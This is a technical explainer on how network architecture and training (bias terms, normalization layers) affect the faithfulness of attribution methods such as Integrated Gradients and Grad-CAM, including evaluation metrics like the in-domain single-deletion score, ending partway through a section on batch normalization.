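# How architecture and training affect the attribution of neural network outputs

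## What an attribution is and how its faithfulness is compared across models

An attribution is a set of scores for one output of a neural network. Each score represents how much one part of the input, such as a pixel or word, or one component inside the network contributed to that output. For an image classifier, the scores usually appear as a heatmap over the image, brightest on the pixels that contributed most to the output. Developers use these heatmaps to find out why a model made a mistake, and a doctor might use one to see which part of a scan led to a model's diagnosis. Most attributions are post-hoc, meaning they are computed on a trained network that wasn't designed to produce them.

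An attribution can be wrong, as when a heatmap highlights a boat but the network relied on the water around it. Researchers call an attribution faithful when its scores match what the network does. Faithfulness depends on both the method that produced the scores and the network. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt et al., 2024) tested eight attribution methods on twelve language models that classify texts. It measured faithfulness on a scale from the worst to the best result that any attribution could get on each network. On Yelp customer reviews, the best method scored 0.75 on BERT and 0.44 on its close relative RoBERTa, although both had learned the task from the same film reviews. The other seven methods also did better on BERT. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2024) found similar gaps between image classifiers.

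Edin and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that most attribution methods rely on simplifying assumptions, such as features acting independently, and that some networks satisfy those assumptions better than others. If they are right, a network's design and training partly determine how well its outputs can be explained. Finding out which designs help requires a measure of faithfulness whose scores are comparable across networks, and the usual measures don't provide this.

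### The basic attribution methods

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gave the definition that much of the field still uses. If a network is a function $F$ with input $x = (x_1, \ldots, x_n)$, an attribution is a vector $(a_1, \ldots, a_n)$ in which $a_i$ is the contribution of $x_i$ to $F(x)$, relative to a baseline $x'$. The baseline is a reference input that represents the absence of features, such as a black image. For a classifier, $F(x)$ is usually a logit, the raw score for one class before the softmax function turns the scores of all classes into probabilities.

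Many methods aim at completeness, the property that the scores add up to the change in output between baseline and input:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i = F(x) - F(x')$$

A looser version of completeness requires only that the attributions add up to $F(x)$. Under either version, completeness alone does not determine the attributions. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) notes that there are as many unknowns as features and only one prediction to divide among them, so infinitely many attributions qualify.

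The simplest method is the plain gradient, $a_i = \partial F / \partial x_i$, which is the slope of the output as feature $i$ changes a little. Input×Gradient multiplies that slope by the feature's own value:

$$a_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

In a linear model $F(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i$, the plain gradient gives the weight $w_i$, and Input×Gradient gives $w_i x_i$, which is exactly what the feature adds to the output. Neural networks are not linear, and Sundararajan and colleagues show how the gradient can mislead using a one-variable network, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The output rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays flat after that. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so both methods give the input no credit, even though only the input could have raised the output from 0 to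 1.

Their own method, Integrated Gradients, averages the slope along the straight line from the baseline to the input and then multiplies by the distance:

$$a_i = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

In the example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second. The average slope is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so the input gets the correct score of 1. Integrated Gradients always satisfies completeness, and in practice 20 to 300 gradient computations approximate the integral well enough. However, the scores depend on the baseline. If a pixel has the same value as the baseline, the factor $x_i - x_i'$ is zero, so its score is zero no matter how much the pixel mattered to the output.

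Three other methods come up often. Grad-CAM works at the last convolutional layer of an image network: it weights each channel of that layer by the average gradient of the class score, adds the weighted channels together and keeps the positive part, which gives a coarse but readable map. Occlusion covers one region of the input at a time and records how far the output falls. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the output score and hands it back through the network layer by layer, with fixed rules for dividing it up. (One common variant comes out equal to Input×Gradient up to a scaling factor, as Wang and colleagues note.)

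Attribution methods often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. The methods can't all be faithful, and you can't tell which ones are by looking at the heatmaps.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and stability

Looking at the heatmaps measures plausibility, which is how convincing an attribution seems to people, rather than faithfulness. Sundararajan and colleagues describe a photograph of a cabbage butterfly in which Integrated Gradients also marks the pixels of the leaf under it. Grading the map by the share of credit that falls inside a box around the butterfly would count the leaf as an error, even though the leaf may well have helped the network. Any test that compares attributions with human annotations has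 this problem, because the annotations record what a person would have relied on.

An attribution is stable if it changes little when the input or output changes slightly. Stability is often desirable, but it does not guarantee faithfulness. A method that ignored the network and always highlighted the middle of the image would be perfectly stable. Conversely, an attribution that changes sharply after a tiny change to the image may accurately describe a network whose behavior also changed sharply. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) argues that existing stability tests can therefore count a weakness of the network against the attribution method, and proposes a metric meant to separate the two.

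The distinction matters when studying network design because a change can improve one of these quantities without affecting the others. Adversarial training teaches a network to withstand small malicious changes to its input. Networks trained this way produce maps that people find more plausible, but *EvalAttAI* (2023) found no consensus on whether the maps were also more faithful.

### Why deletion tests mislead

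The natural way to test faithfulness is to change the input and measure the effect on the output. If the scores are right, deleting the parts with high scores should hurt the output more than deleting the parts with low ones. In the most common version, incremental deletion, the tester removes pixels or patches in order of their scores and tracks the output. Insertion starts from a blank or blurred image and adds the highest-scoring pixels first. The two tests need not agree, because deletion mostly gives the network photographs with holes in them, while insertion gives it fragments on an empty background. *EvalAttAI* reports that they appear to contradict each other.

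A photograph with black squares in it is unlike anything in the training data. If the output drops when a patch is blacked out, the patch may have been important, or the network may be reacting unpredictably to an unfamiliar image. Sundararajan and colleagues warned of this in 2017, writing that every empirical test they could think of could not separate errors caused by the perturbed data, the model and the attribution method, so they turned to axioms.

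In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). It deletes the pixels that an attribution ranks highest across the whole training set, trains a new network on the damaged images, and measures its accuracy. The network is therefore tested on the kind of images it was trained on. But the shape of the deleted region can reveal the class, for example when it outlines a bird. Each attribution method also requires its own retrained network, so the methods are no longer compared on the same model.

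*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) measured how far wrong these tests can go. The researchers took an attribution map from an established method and added random noise in steps from none to 100 percent, producing six maps that a sound test should rank from the clean map to pure noise. A score of −1 meant that a test recovered this order perfectly. For Grad-CAM maps on a ResNet trained on small photographs in 100 classes, plain deletion of the top pixels scored 0.81 and ROAR scored 0.99, so both came close to ranking the maps backwards. On a second image set, plain deletion did well (−0.97), but ROAR failed again (0.63). Zheng and colleagues' own test fine-tunes the network once on images with parts removed at random rather than by attribution, and never deletes more than was removed during fine-tuning. It scored −0.60 and −1.00 on the same two sets.

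Deletion scores also depend on what replaces the removed features. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) scored more than 15 attribution methods by deletion on one ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, and the ranking changed substantially depending on whether the replacement was zeros, noise, blur or something else. They also proved that this can happen even in a linear model. Replacing feature $i$ by zero changes the model's output by $w_i x_i$, so the deletion test favors Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients and occlusion. Adding random noise to the feature changes the output in proportion to $w_i$ alone, so the test favors the plain gradient. Insertion gave steadier rankings, but this was because about 80 percent of the insertion score came from images far outside the training distribution.

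Comparing networks is harder than comparing methods on one network, because the size of a drop depends on the network's calibration, or how its confidence relates to its evidence. Suppose a two-class network favors the correct class by a logit margin of 4, and removing the top patch reduces the margin to 1. The probability of the correct class falls from 0.98 to 0.73, a drop of 0.25. Doubling every logit leaves the network's decisions and its ranking of the patches unchanged, but the probability now falls from nearly 1.00 to 0.88, a drop of only 0.12. Incremental deletion would therefore give different scores to two networks that work in the same way.

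Edin and colleagues found a second reason, unrelated to confidence. They took two linear models with four inputs, all equal to 1, so that the weights are the correct attributions: (0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.4) for one model and (0.0, 0.1, 0.7, 0.2) for the other. Deleting features from largest weight to smallest and averaging the total drop in output after each deletion gives 0.75 for the first model and 0.90 for the second. Both attributions are correct, but the second model scores higher because it concentrates its weight on fewer features. In real language models, the best attainable score averaged about 0.3 for one network and 0.8 for another on the same data. Edin and colleagues counted eleven studies at leading venues that compare such unnormalized scores across models, several of them to argue that a training method makes models more interpretable. When they rescaled the scores to each network's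 attainable range, the ranking of networks often changed considerably, while the ranking of attribution methods within a network mostly stayed the same.

### The in-domain single-deletion score

Hesse and colleagues designed a test to get around both problems, the unfamiliar images and the dependence on calibration. They call it the in-domain single-deletion score, or IDSDS. It divides each image into 16 patches that do not overlap. For each patch the tester deletes that patch alone, records how far the logit of the correct class falls, and adds up the attribution inside the patch. The score is the rank correlation between the two lists, averaged over all $N$ images:

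$$\text{IDSDS} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} r\Big( \big\langle A(f_{t_n}, x_n)_{p_m} \big\rangle, \; \big\langle f_{t_n}(x_n) - f_{t_n}(x_n^{p_m}) \big\rangle \Big)$$

Here $f_{t_n}(x_n)$ is the logit of the correct class $t_n$ for image $x_n$, $x_n^{p_m}$ is the same image without patch $p_m$, and $A(f_{t_n}, x_n)_{p_m}$ is the total attribution in that patch. The angle brackets collect the values for all 16 patches. Spearman's rank correlation, $r$, ranges from −1 (opposite order) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (same order).

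Before the test, the network is fine-tuned for 30 more epochs, with one random patch replaced by zeros in half of the images. This proportion matches the test, which compares each intact image with 16 damaged copies, one for each patch, and so gives intact and damaged images equal weight. Because the patch is chosen at random, its position carries no information about the class, and the same fine-tuned network works for every attribution method.

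A small example with four patches shows the arithmetic. Say the attributions are 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and −0.1, and deleting the patches lowers the logit by 2.0, 0.3, 0.9 and −0.2 (the last deletion raises it slightly). The attributions rank the patches 1, 2, 3, 4. The drops rank them 1, 3, 2, 4. Two patches are out of place by one rank each, so the squared differences sum to 2, and

$$r = 1 - \frac{6 \times 2}{4 \times (4^2 - 1)} = 0.8$$

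Doubling every logit would double the drops but keep their order, so the result would still be 0.8. The correct attributions for both of Edin and colleagues' linear models score 1 because they equal the drops. An attribution that listed the single-patch drops would score 1 on any network, so the highest achievable score is the same for every network, which is not true of the older deletion scores.

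A list of how much the output drops when each patch is removed is itself an attribution, called occlusion. The IDSDS therefore measures how well other methods agree with occlusion, done at a resolution of 16 patches on a fine-tuned network. Edin and colleagues mention a standing criticism of perturbation tests in general, that they may measure similarity between methods. The criticism seems tolerable here because the effect of removing a patch is a fact about the network, and that effect is most of what people mean by importance. But the results do depend heavily on how patches are removed.

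Hesse and colleagues checked whether several of their choices affected the ranking of methods. When they repeated the fine-tuning and the test with random noise in place of zeros, the new ranking correlated at 0.99 with the original. With a blurred image, the correlation was 0.96. Using 4 patches instead of 16 gave a correlation of 0.93, and using 64 gave 0.9, although with 64 patches most methods scored between 0 and 0.06 and the test hardly separated them. Five networks fine-tuned from different random seeds produced nearly identical rankings, with correlations of at least 0.996.

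These results were much more stable across baselines than those Picard and colleagues found for ordinary deletion on the same architecture. Fine-tuning probably explains part of the difference, since the network had been trained on each replacement before the test. Deleting only one patch, rather than most of the image as ordinary deletion does, probably helps too. But Hesse and colleagues tried only three baselines, and as with linear models, a feature's contribution still depends in principle on what replaces it.

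### Scores on a ResNet-50

The table gives Hesse and colleagues' results for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. It shows the IDSDS alongside scores from the same single-deletion test without fine-tuning and from incremental deletion. Higher scores are better in every column, but only the order within a column is meaningful.

| Attribution method | IDSDS | Single deletion, no fine-tuning | Incremental deletion |
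|---|---|---|---|
| Input×Gradient | 0.07 | 0.056 | 0.124 |
| Plain gradient (absolute values) | 0.127 | 0.183 | 0.196 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 0.196 | 0.208 | 0.162 |
| Integrated Gradients, uniform random baseline | 0.255 | 0.261 | 0.198 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.236 | 0.342 | 0.537 |

Random attributions would average about zero, and the best post-hoc method reaches only 0.255, so on a standard network even a good attribution gives only a rough idea of which patches matter most. BagNet-33, a network designed to be explainable, reached 0.797. Grad-CAM leads clearly when the damaged images are unfamiliar to the network but falls slightly behind Integrated Gradients when they are familiar, so its reputation may come partly from how it is tested.

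Integrated Gradients did better with a random baseline than with zeros, which is surprising because the test itself replaces patches with zeros, so one would expect a zero baseline to win. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (Kavak and Wachinger, 2026) offers a likely reason. A constant baseline gives almost no credit to pixels near that constant, while random noise doesn't single out any particular color. In the paper's experiments on three datasets and two classifiers, averaging Integrated Gradients over several noise baselines ranked first among 15 methods on seven of nine measures. Those measures include ordinary deletion and insertion, which are flawed, but it is somewhat reassuring that such different tests agree.

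The protocol also affects whether to take the absolute value of each attribution score, a question that earlier work had considered settled. Doing so improves results under incremental deletion, but under the IDSDS it lowers the result for Integrated Gradients with a random baseline from 0.255 to 0.125. Hesse and colleagues traced the difference to how much of the image is deleted. When they recomputed the attributions after every deletion step, so that each map had to account only for a small change, signed scores also did better under incremental deletion.

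### Limits of the test, and later work on faithfulness metrics

The IDSDS does not measure where the credit falls inside a patch, so a map could put all of a patch's credit on the wrong corner without lowering its score. Testing single pixels would take far too many passes through the network, and choosing the pixels by image content would bring back the leak that made ROAR unreliable.

Fine-tuning is a more serious worry, because the network being tested is no longer quite the one to be explained. The ResNet-50's accuracy on intact images barely changed, from 76.1 to 76.9 percent. Hesse and colleagues also compared the probabilities that the two versions assign to the correct class and found a mean difference of 0.049, against 0.133 between a ResNet-50 and a VGG-16. That comparison is lenient, since VGG-16 is an older and quite different classifier. Accuracy on images missing their most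 important patch rose from 41.9 to 54.0 percent, so fine-tuning did change the response to deletion, which is what the test measures. BagNet-33 gained four percentage points even on intact images. The results are best read as describing networks closely related to the originals.

Deleting one patch at a time also misses redundancy. If a network can recognize a dog from either of two patches, removing just one changes nothing, so both look unimportant. The linear datamodeling score, which *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) uses for language models, removes many different sets of inputs and correlates the actual effects with the summed attributions of each set. If each dog patch is given 0.5, the sums are 0.5 for removing either patch and 1 for removing both, which puts the three possible removals in the right order. Edin and colleagues use a similar case to argue that no list of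 separate scores can be right about both the single removals and the joint one, and they expect correlation-based tests in general to handle such interactions poorly. Hesse and colleagues reply, in effect, that every explanation simplifies and that there is no single correct degree of simplification. This seems fair, but comparisons between networks remain ambiguous, because a low IDSDS may mean either that the attributions are poor or that the network combines its patches in ways that single deletions do not capture.

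Later work has mostly supported fine-tuning before the test. The best independent evidence comes from Zheng and colleagues, whose experiments had a known order to recover and covered time series and text as well as images. For language models, *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) had already found that masked texts consistently stay within the training distribution only if the fine-tuning included masks. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) raises a different objection to existing tests. When the attribution determines how much of the text is removed, methods whose scores are distributed differently remove different amounts of information, which makes the comparison unfair. This objection doesn't apply to the IDSDS, which makes the same 16 deletions whatever the attribution.

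Some researchers now optimize attributions directly for the faithfulness tests. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) trains a second network to produce attributions with the best possible insertion curve. Insertion measures faithfulness imperfectly, so a high insertion score from such a method is weaker evidence of faithfulness than the same score from a method that was not trained on it.

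In the most general challenge, *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that any two of three established criteria can rank two explanations of the same output of the same model in opposite orders. Shanklin et al. argue that this happens because "faithful" leaves open which changes to the input count, what the scores should predict about them, and how to combine the results, and not because of measurement error. Whoever picks a test therefore has to justify those choices by the intended use. The IDSDS can be justified for comparing networks because a network's confidence scale cannot affect it and its maximum is the same for every model. Neither property is much help to an auditor who needs to know whether an explanation of one particular decision is complete, and a test that removes several parts of the input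 together would be a better choice for that purpose.

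## Bias terms

A bias term is a constant that a neuron adds to the weighted sum of its inputs before applying its activation function. Almost all networks have bias terms, and they complicate attribution because they affect the output but do not belong to any pixel or word. A method that divides the output among the inputs must either leave out the biases' share or give it to features that did not produce it. One solution is to train the network without biases. This makes the simplest attribution method, Input×Gradient, equal to Integrated Gradients and slightly reduces accuracy, but evidence is mixed on whether removing biases improves the best available attributions.

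### The part of the output that gradients miss

For any given input, each ReLU in a network is either on, passing its value through unchanged, or off, outputting zero. As long as no ReLU switches, the network only multiplies by constants and adds, so near the input $x$ it is a linear model:

$$F(x) = w \cdot x + b$$

Here $w$ is the gradient of the output at $x$, and $b$ is the total that the biases contribute to the output. Input×Gradient scores add up to $w \cdot x$, so their sum differs from the output by exactly $b$.

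In a deep network, $b$ depends on which ReLUs are on, so it changes from image to image and can carry information about the class. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which the bias part alone classified more than 30 percent of test photographs correctly among 100 classes. If the network were linear everywhere, $b$ would be the same for every input and one could ignore it.

Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, divided $b$ among the individual biases. While no ReLU switches, the output is linear in the biases as well as in the inputs, so each bias $b_j$ contributes its own value times the gradient with respect to it:

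$$F(x) = \sum_i x_i \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i} + \sum_j b_j \frac{\partial F}{\partial b_j}$$

This full-gradient decomposition is exact for any ReLU network, as long as the second sum includes the constants inside batch normalization layers, which are often much larger than the ordinary biases. As Sarpong and Commey point out, the terms add up to $F(x)$, not to its difference from a baseline. For the network $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ at $x = 2$, where the gradient is zero, the decomposition attributes the whole output to the outer constant 1. It doesn't show that raising the input from 0 to 2 raised the output.

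Srinivas and Fleuret also proved that input scores alone cannot, in general, have both of two desirable properties. One is completeness, in the weak sense that the scores and the input together determine the output. The other is that the scores stay the same as long as the network applies the same linear model. A linear model with $D$ inputs has $D + 1$ parameters, the weights and the bias, but there are only $D$ scores. Different models must therefore share the same scores, so the scores and the input can't always determine the output. The result does not apply to ReLU networks without biases, because their linear models have no extra parameter.

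Srinivas and Fleuret's FullGrad method draws a heatmap from the full gradient by taking the absolute values of the bias contributions in each convolutional layer, rescaling them to a common range, enlarging them to the size of the image and adding them up. The resulting heatmap no longer sums to the output. FullGrad did better than Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients in a deletion test and in ROAR, but the biases may not be the reason. In *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations*, Grabska-Barwińska (2020) compared heatmaps made from a VGG-16's biases with heatmaps made from its neurons' activations. The activation heatmaps did better in every layer, and the sum of just the top three layers' activation heatmaps beat a close variant of FullGrad. Grabska-Barwińska concluded that FullGrad works because it combines many layers. *LibraGrad* (2024) describes FullGrad+, a variant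 for vision transformers that adds each layer's activation map to the bias maps.

### Euler's identity and networks without biases

A function is homogeneous of degree $k$ if multiplying its input by any positive number $a$ multiplies its output by $a^k$:

$$F(ax) = a^k F(x)$$

Differentiating both sides with respect to $a$ and then setting $a = 1$ gives Euler's identity:

$$\sum_i x_i \frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x_i} = k \, F(x)$$

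A ReLU network without biases is homogeneous of degree 1. If every pixel value triples, every weighted sum in the first layer triples. No sum changes sign, so the same ReLUs stay on and their outputs triple. The outputs of average pooling also triple, as do those of max pooling, which selects the same neurons as before. The same happens in each later layer, so the logits triple. Euler's identity with $k = 1$ then implies that the Input×Gradient scores add up to $F(x)$. Since the network outputs zero for a zero input, the scores also add up to $F(x) - F(0)$, so both versions of completeness hold.

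Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, proved a stronger result. Differentiating the definition of homogeneity with respect to $x_i$ shows that the gradient at $\alpha x$ is $\alpha^{k-1}$ times the gradient at $x$. If $g_i$ is the gradient at $x$ with respect to feature $i$, Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline then simplifies to

$$x_i \, g_i \int_0^1 \alpha^{k-1} \, d\alpha = \frac{x_i \, g_i}{k}$$

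For $k = 1$, Integrated Gradients equals Input×Gradient, so one gradient computation replaces the roughly 128 that the integral needed to converge in experiments. For $k = 2$, which arises when a network multiplies two signals together, Integrated Gradients is half of Input×Gradient.

Without biases, the boundaries at which ReLUs switch all pass through zero, so the straight line from zero to the input never crosses one and the gradient is constant along it. With biases, the line can cross many boundaries, and the gradient can change at each crossing. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) computes Integrated Gradients exactly for ReLU networks by finding the crossings and adding up the contributions of the segments between them, where the gradient is constant.

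A bias can make Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients disagree, even for a single neuron. The neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ outputs 1 at the input (1, 1). Its gradient there is (1, 1), so Input×Gradient gives (1, 1), which adds up to 2 instead of 1. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The neuron is off for the first half of the line and on for the second, so the average gradient is 0.5 for each input. Integrated Gradients therefore gives (0.5, 0.5), which adds up to 1. Without the bias, the neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$ outputs 2, and both methods give (1, 1).

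With the bias, the neuron needs both inputs to turn on, so deleting either one or both (setting them to zero) lowers the output by 1. No pair of scores can match all three deletions, because each score would have to be 1, and so would their sum. Input×Gradient's scores match the single deletions, and Integrated Gradients' scores match the joint deletion. Without the bias, deleting one input lowers the output by 1 and deleting both lowers it by 2, so the scores (1, 1) match all three deletions.

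### Accuracy and attribution benchmarks

Hesse and colleagues trained three image classifiers on ImageNet with and without biases. One was a ResNet-50 variant without normalization layers. In the table, a prediction counts as correct if the right class is among the network's top five. The gap is the average difference between a feature's Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients scores, as a percentage of the Integrated Gradients score.

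| Network | Accuracy with biases | Accuracy without | Gap with biases | Gap without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.21% | 78.54% | 79.0% | 1.2% |
| VGG16 | 90.44% | 90.25% | 97.8% | 0.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 92.56% | 91.12% | 93.8% | 0.0% |

The two methods typically differ by almost the full size of the score in ordinary networks, but they agree in networks without biases, apart from small errors in approximating the integral. Removing the biases reduces accuracy only slightly, although top-five accuracy understates the loss. In the 2024 benchmark by Hesse and colleagues, it lowered the top-one accuracy of a ResNet-50 without batch normalization from 75.8 to 73.5 percent.

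The 2021 paper also tested attributions on AlexNet by blurring pixels in the order of their scores. Two of the measures in the next table track the logit of the correct class while only features with positive scores or only features with negative scores are kept. The other two track accuracy while the features with the largest scores of either sign are kept or removed.

| Measure | Integrated Gradients, with biases | Integrated Gradients, no biases | Input×Gradient, no biases | Plain gradient, no biases |
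|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit, keeping positive features (higher is better) | 7.57 | 7.38 | 7.38 | 3.87 |
| Logit, keeping negative features (lower is better) | 1.67 | 2.21 | 2.21 | 4.34 |
| Accuracy, keeping top features (higher is better) | 25.22 | 21.79 | 21.83 | 19.75 |
| Accuracy, removing top features (lower is better) | 11.12 | 11.68 | 11.68 | 11.25 |

One gradient computation does as well as 128 on the network without biases, as the proof predicts. But the table contains no evidence that removing biases made the best attributions more faithful, since Integrated Gradients scored better on the ordinary AlexNet by all four measures. Those scores don't show that the ordinary network is easier to explain, because the measures depend on each network's logits and accuracy. The comparison also leaves out Input×Gradient, the single-gradient method, on the ordinary AlexNet, so it doesn't show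 how much removing biases improved that method.

The clearest practical benefit is speed, which matters most when training uses attributions. An attribution prior is a training penalty that, for example, discourages a network from relying on the background of a photograph. It requires new attributions at every step. Hesse and colleagues tested a prior that favors reliance on few features. They trained each network on only 100 people from a US health survey to predict whether people would be alive ten years later. Input×Gradient without biases gave better predictions than the other methods that use one gradient per step. Expected Gradients, which averages over many baselines, needed about 32 samples per step to match it and did slightly better with more. On a ResNet-50, using 32 samples made each training step about 130 times slower.

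### Does removing biases improve the best attributions?

In their 2024 benchmark, Hesse and colleagues compared such networks using the IDSDS. Removing batch normalization from a ResNet-50 raised the score of every attribution method they examined, and then removing the remaining biases raised the scores of almost all of them further. Both changes also helped almost all methods on a VGG-16. The gains were not limited to Input×Gradient, the method that the proof is about. However, the results appear only as plots of how the methods shift, and across the benchmark less accurate networks tended to score higher, so part of the gain may come from whatever makes the network without biases less accurate. (B-cos networks, an explainable design, also drop biases, but they change how the weights work too and so can't isolate the effect.)

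Grabska-Barwińska had reached a less favorable conclusion in 2020. The study first set the biases of more than 20 trained ImageNet classifiers to zero. Most of the classifiers with batch normalization stopped working, but five of the six without it lost less than 1 percent in accuracy. Their logits shrank by a roughly constant factor, which lowered their confidence but barely changed their answers. Grabska-Barwińska then gradually reduced the biases of a VGG-16 and a ResNet-50 to zero while training each network to reproduce its original outputs. The VGG-16 recovered all of its original accuracy, and the ResNet-50 recovered more than 99 percent of its own.

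Removing the biases hardly changed the VGG-16's heatmaps. Grabska-Barwińska computed a heatmap at each layer of the ResNet-50 by multiplying the neurons' activations by their gradients. For a photograph of a gazelle, the original network gave the correct class a score of 18.3, but the heatmaps of many layers had negative totals. In the network without biases, the total at every layer was 20.2, exactly that network's score for the class.

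Grabska-Barwińska suggests that biases let a neuron pass on a signal with its sign reversed. Suppose a neuron computes $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(10 - x)$ and the next layer computes $10 - h$. For $x = 3$, the neuron's activation is 7 and the output is 3, so the two layers have copied the input. Yet the neuron's attribution is −7, and the remaining +10 comes from the next layer's bias. A heatmap of the neuron's layer would show evidence against a class where the input contained evidence for it. Without biases, copying a positive input through one neuron requires positive weights, so the attribution stays positive.

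To test the heatmaps, Grabska-Barwińska deleted pixels from the least important upward until the network's prediction changed, and compared this with deleting pixels in the order given by a different image's heatmap. Removing the biases clearly improved the signed heatmaps of the ResNet-50's middle layers. It did not improve those at the input or those of the top two layers, which were the network's best. When the signs were ignored, removing the biases made little difference overall.

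The two studies' results may differ because Grabska-Barwińska's ResNet-50 learned to imitate a network with biases and may have kept much of how that network works, whereas the 2021 recipe trains a network without biases from the start. Grabska-Barwińska also tested attributions by deleting many pixels from images, which the networks had never been trained to handle. The IDSDS is a more trustworthy test because it deletes only one patch, after fine-tuning the network. Removing biases therefore probably helps attribution in general, but how much it improves the best attributions remains uncertain.

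### Completeness does not guarantee faithfulness

Srinivas and Fleuret give an example in which two complete attributions contradict each other. Their function equals $x_1 + 3x_2$ when both inputs are at most 1, $3x_1 + x_2$ when both exceed 1, and zero otherwise. At (1.5, 1.5) the output is 6. Integrated Gradients gives (2.5, 3.5), while Input×Gradient gives (4.5, 1.5). Both add up to 6, but Integrated Gradients attributes more to $x_2$ and Input×Gradient attributes more to $x_1$.

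Removing biases prevents this conflict because the two methods then coincide, but both can still be wrong. For the bias-free network $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + 1.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_3)$ at (2, 1, 1), the output is 2.5 and both methods give (2, −1, 1.5), which sums to the output and ranks $x_1$ first. But setting $x_1$ to zero lowers the output by only 1, because the first ReLU outputs zero once $x_1$ falls below $x_2$. Setting $x_3$ to zero lowers the output by 1.5, so by that test $x_3$ matters most.

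The IDSDS results for the standard ResNet-50 are consistent with this. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline satisfies completeness, yet it scored below Grad-CAM, which does not.

### What a network loses without biases

A network without biases gives every class a logit of zero when the input is zero, which makes all classes equally likely. This is reasonable for photographs, because after the usual preprocessing a zero image is a uniform field of average color. Homogeneity also means that multiplying the input by a positive number never changes which class has the highest logit. Hesse and colleagues found this useful for images, because lowering the contrast of ImageNet photographs sharply reduced the accuracy of an ordinary AlexNet but did not affect the version without biases.

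For other data, the size of the input may matter. *Lottery Tickets with Nonzero Biases* (2021) proves that a ReLU network with one input and no biases can change slope only at zero, however deep it is. Such a network could not learn that a patient's risk starts to rise at a certain temperature. *Separation and Concentration in Deep Networks* (2020) describes a two-class problem on which a two-layer network without biases errs more than a quarter of the time, however many neurons it has. The same paper reports that such networks classify standard image sets about as well as networks with biases, so the restriction may matter little for photographs.

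The shortcut also works only with a zero baseline, which did worse than a random one on the standard ResNet-50. Using any other baseline requires computing the integral.

A network can also rebuild a bias from any feature that never changes. If $x_3$ is always 1, then $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - x_3)$ has no bias term but behaves like the neuron with a bias of −1. At (1, 1, 1), Input×Gradient gives (1, 1, −1), which is complete but assigns −1 to a feature that carries no information. The health survey data probably contained an equivalent constant, because each attribute was coded as a set of yes-or-no inputs. If exactly one input in each set is 1, the set always sums to 1. That may be why removing the biases hardly affected those predictions. Hesse and colleagues suspect that the layers of their image networks learn some kind of averaging that replaces the missing bias, but they did not test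 this.

Language models provide direct evidence that networks learn their own constants. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that a few internal values are thousands of times larger than the rest and nearly the same for every text. LLaMA2-7B has at most four, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. Setting them to zero cut the model's average accuracy on five tests from 68.95 to 36.75 percent, whereas fixing them at their average values left it at 68.94 percent. When the researchers trained a GPT-2 model with explicit biases in its attention layers, the massive values did not appear. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, concludes that models learn these hidden biases because the softmax in attention forces each token to distribute a fixed total of attention even when nothing is relevant.

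The proof for bias-free ReLU networks does not cover these models, because they are not homogeneous, but they show where an attribution could assign the credit for a rebuilt bias. Sun and colleagues found similar constants in vision transformers, stored at patches whose position varies from image to image. An attribution for such a model could highlight a patch because the model stores a constant there, regardless of what that part of the image shows.

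## Normalization layers

A normalization layer rescales the values inside a network to a standard range, which makes deep networks easier to train. Image classifiers such as ResNet-50 mostly use batch normalization. Once training ends, it only multiplies by one constant and adds another, so it affects attributions mainly through the biases it adds. Transformers use LayerNorm or RMSNorm, which divide by a number computed from the current input. This division makes Input×Gradient scores cancel out. Researchers either treat the divisor as a constant when computing attributions or remove the layers from the trained model. In GPT-2, removing them made one common attribution method exact but did not improve another.

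### Batch normalization

During training, a batch normalization layer subtracts each channel's mean over the current batch of images and divides by its standard deviation over that batch. It then multiplies by a learned scale $\gamma$ and adds a learned shift $\beta$. After training, stored averages replace the batch's mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. As *LibraGrad* notes, the layer then computes

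$$y = \frac{\gamma}{\sigma}\, x + \left(\beta - \frac{\mu \gamma}{\sigma}\right)$$

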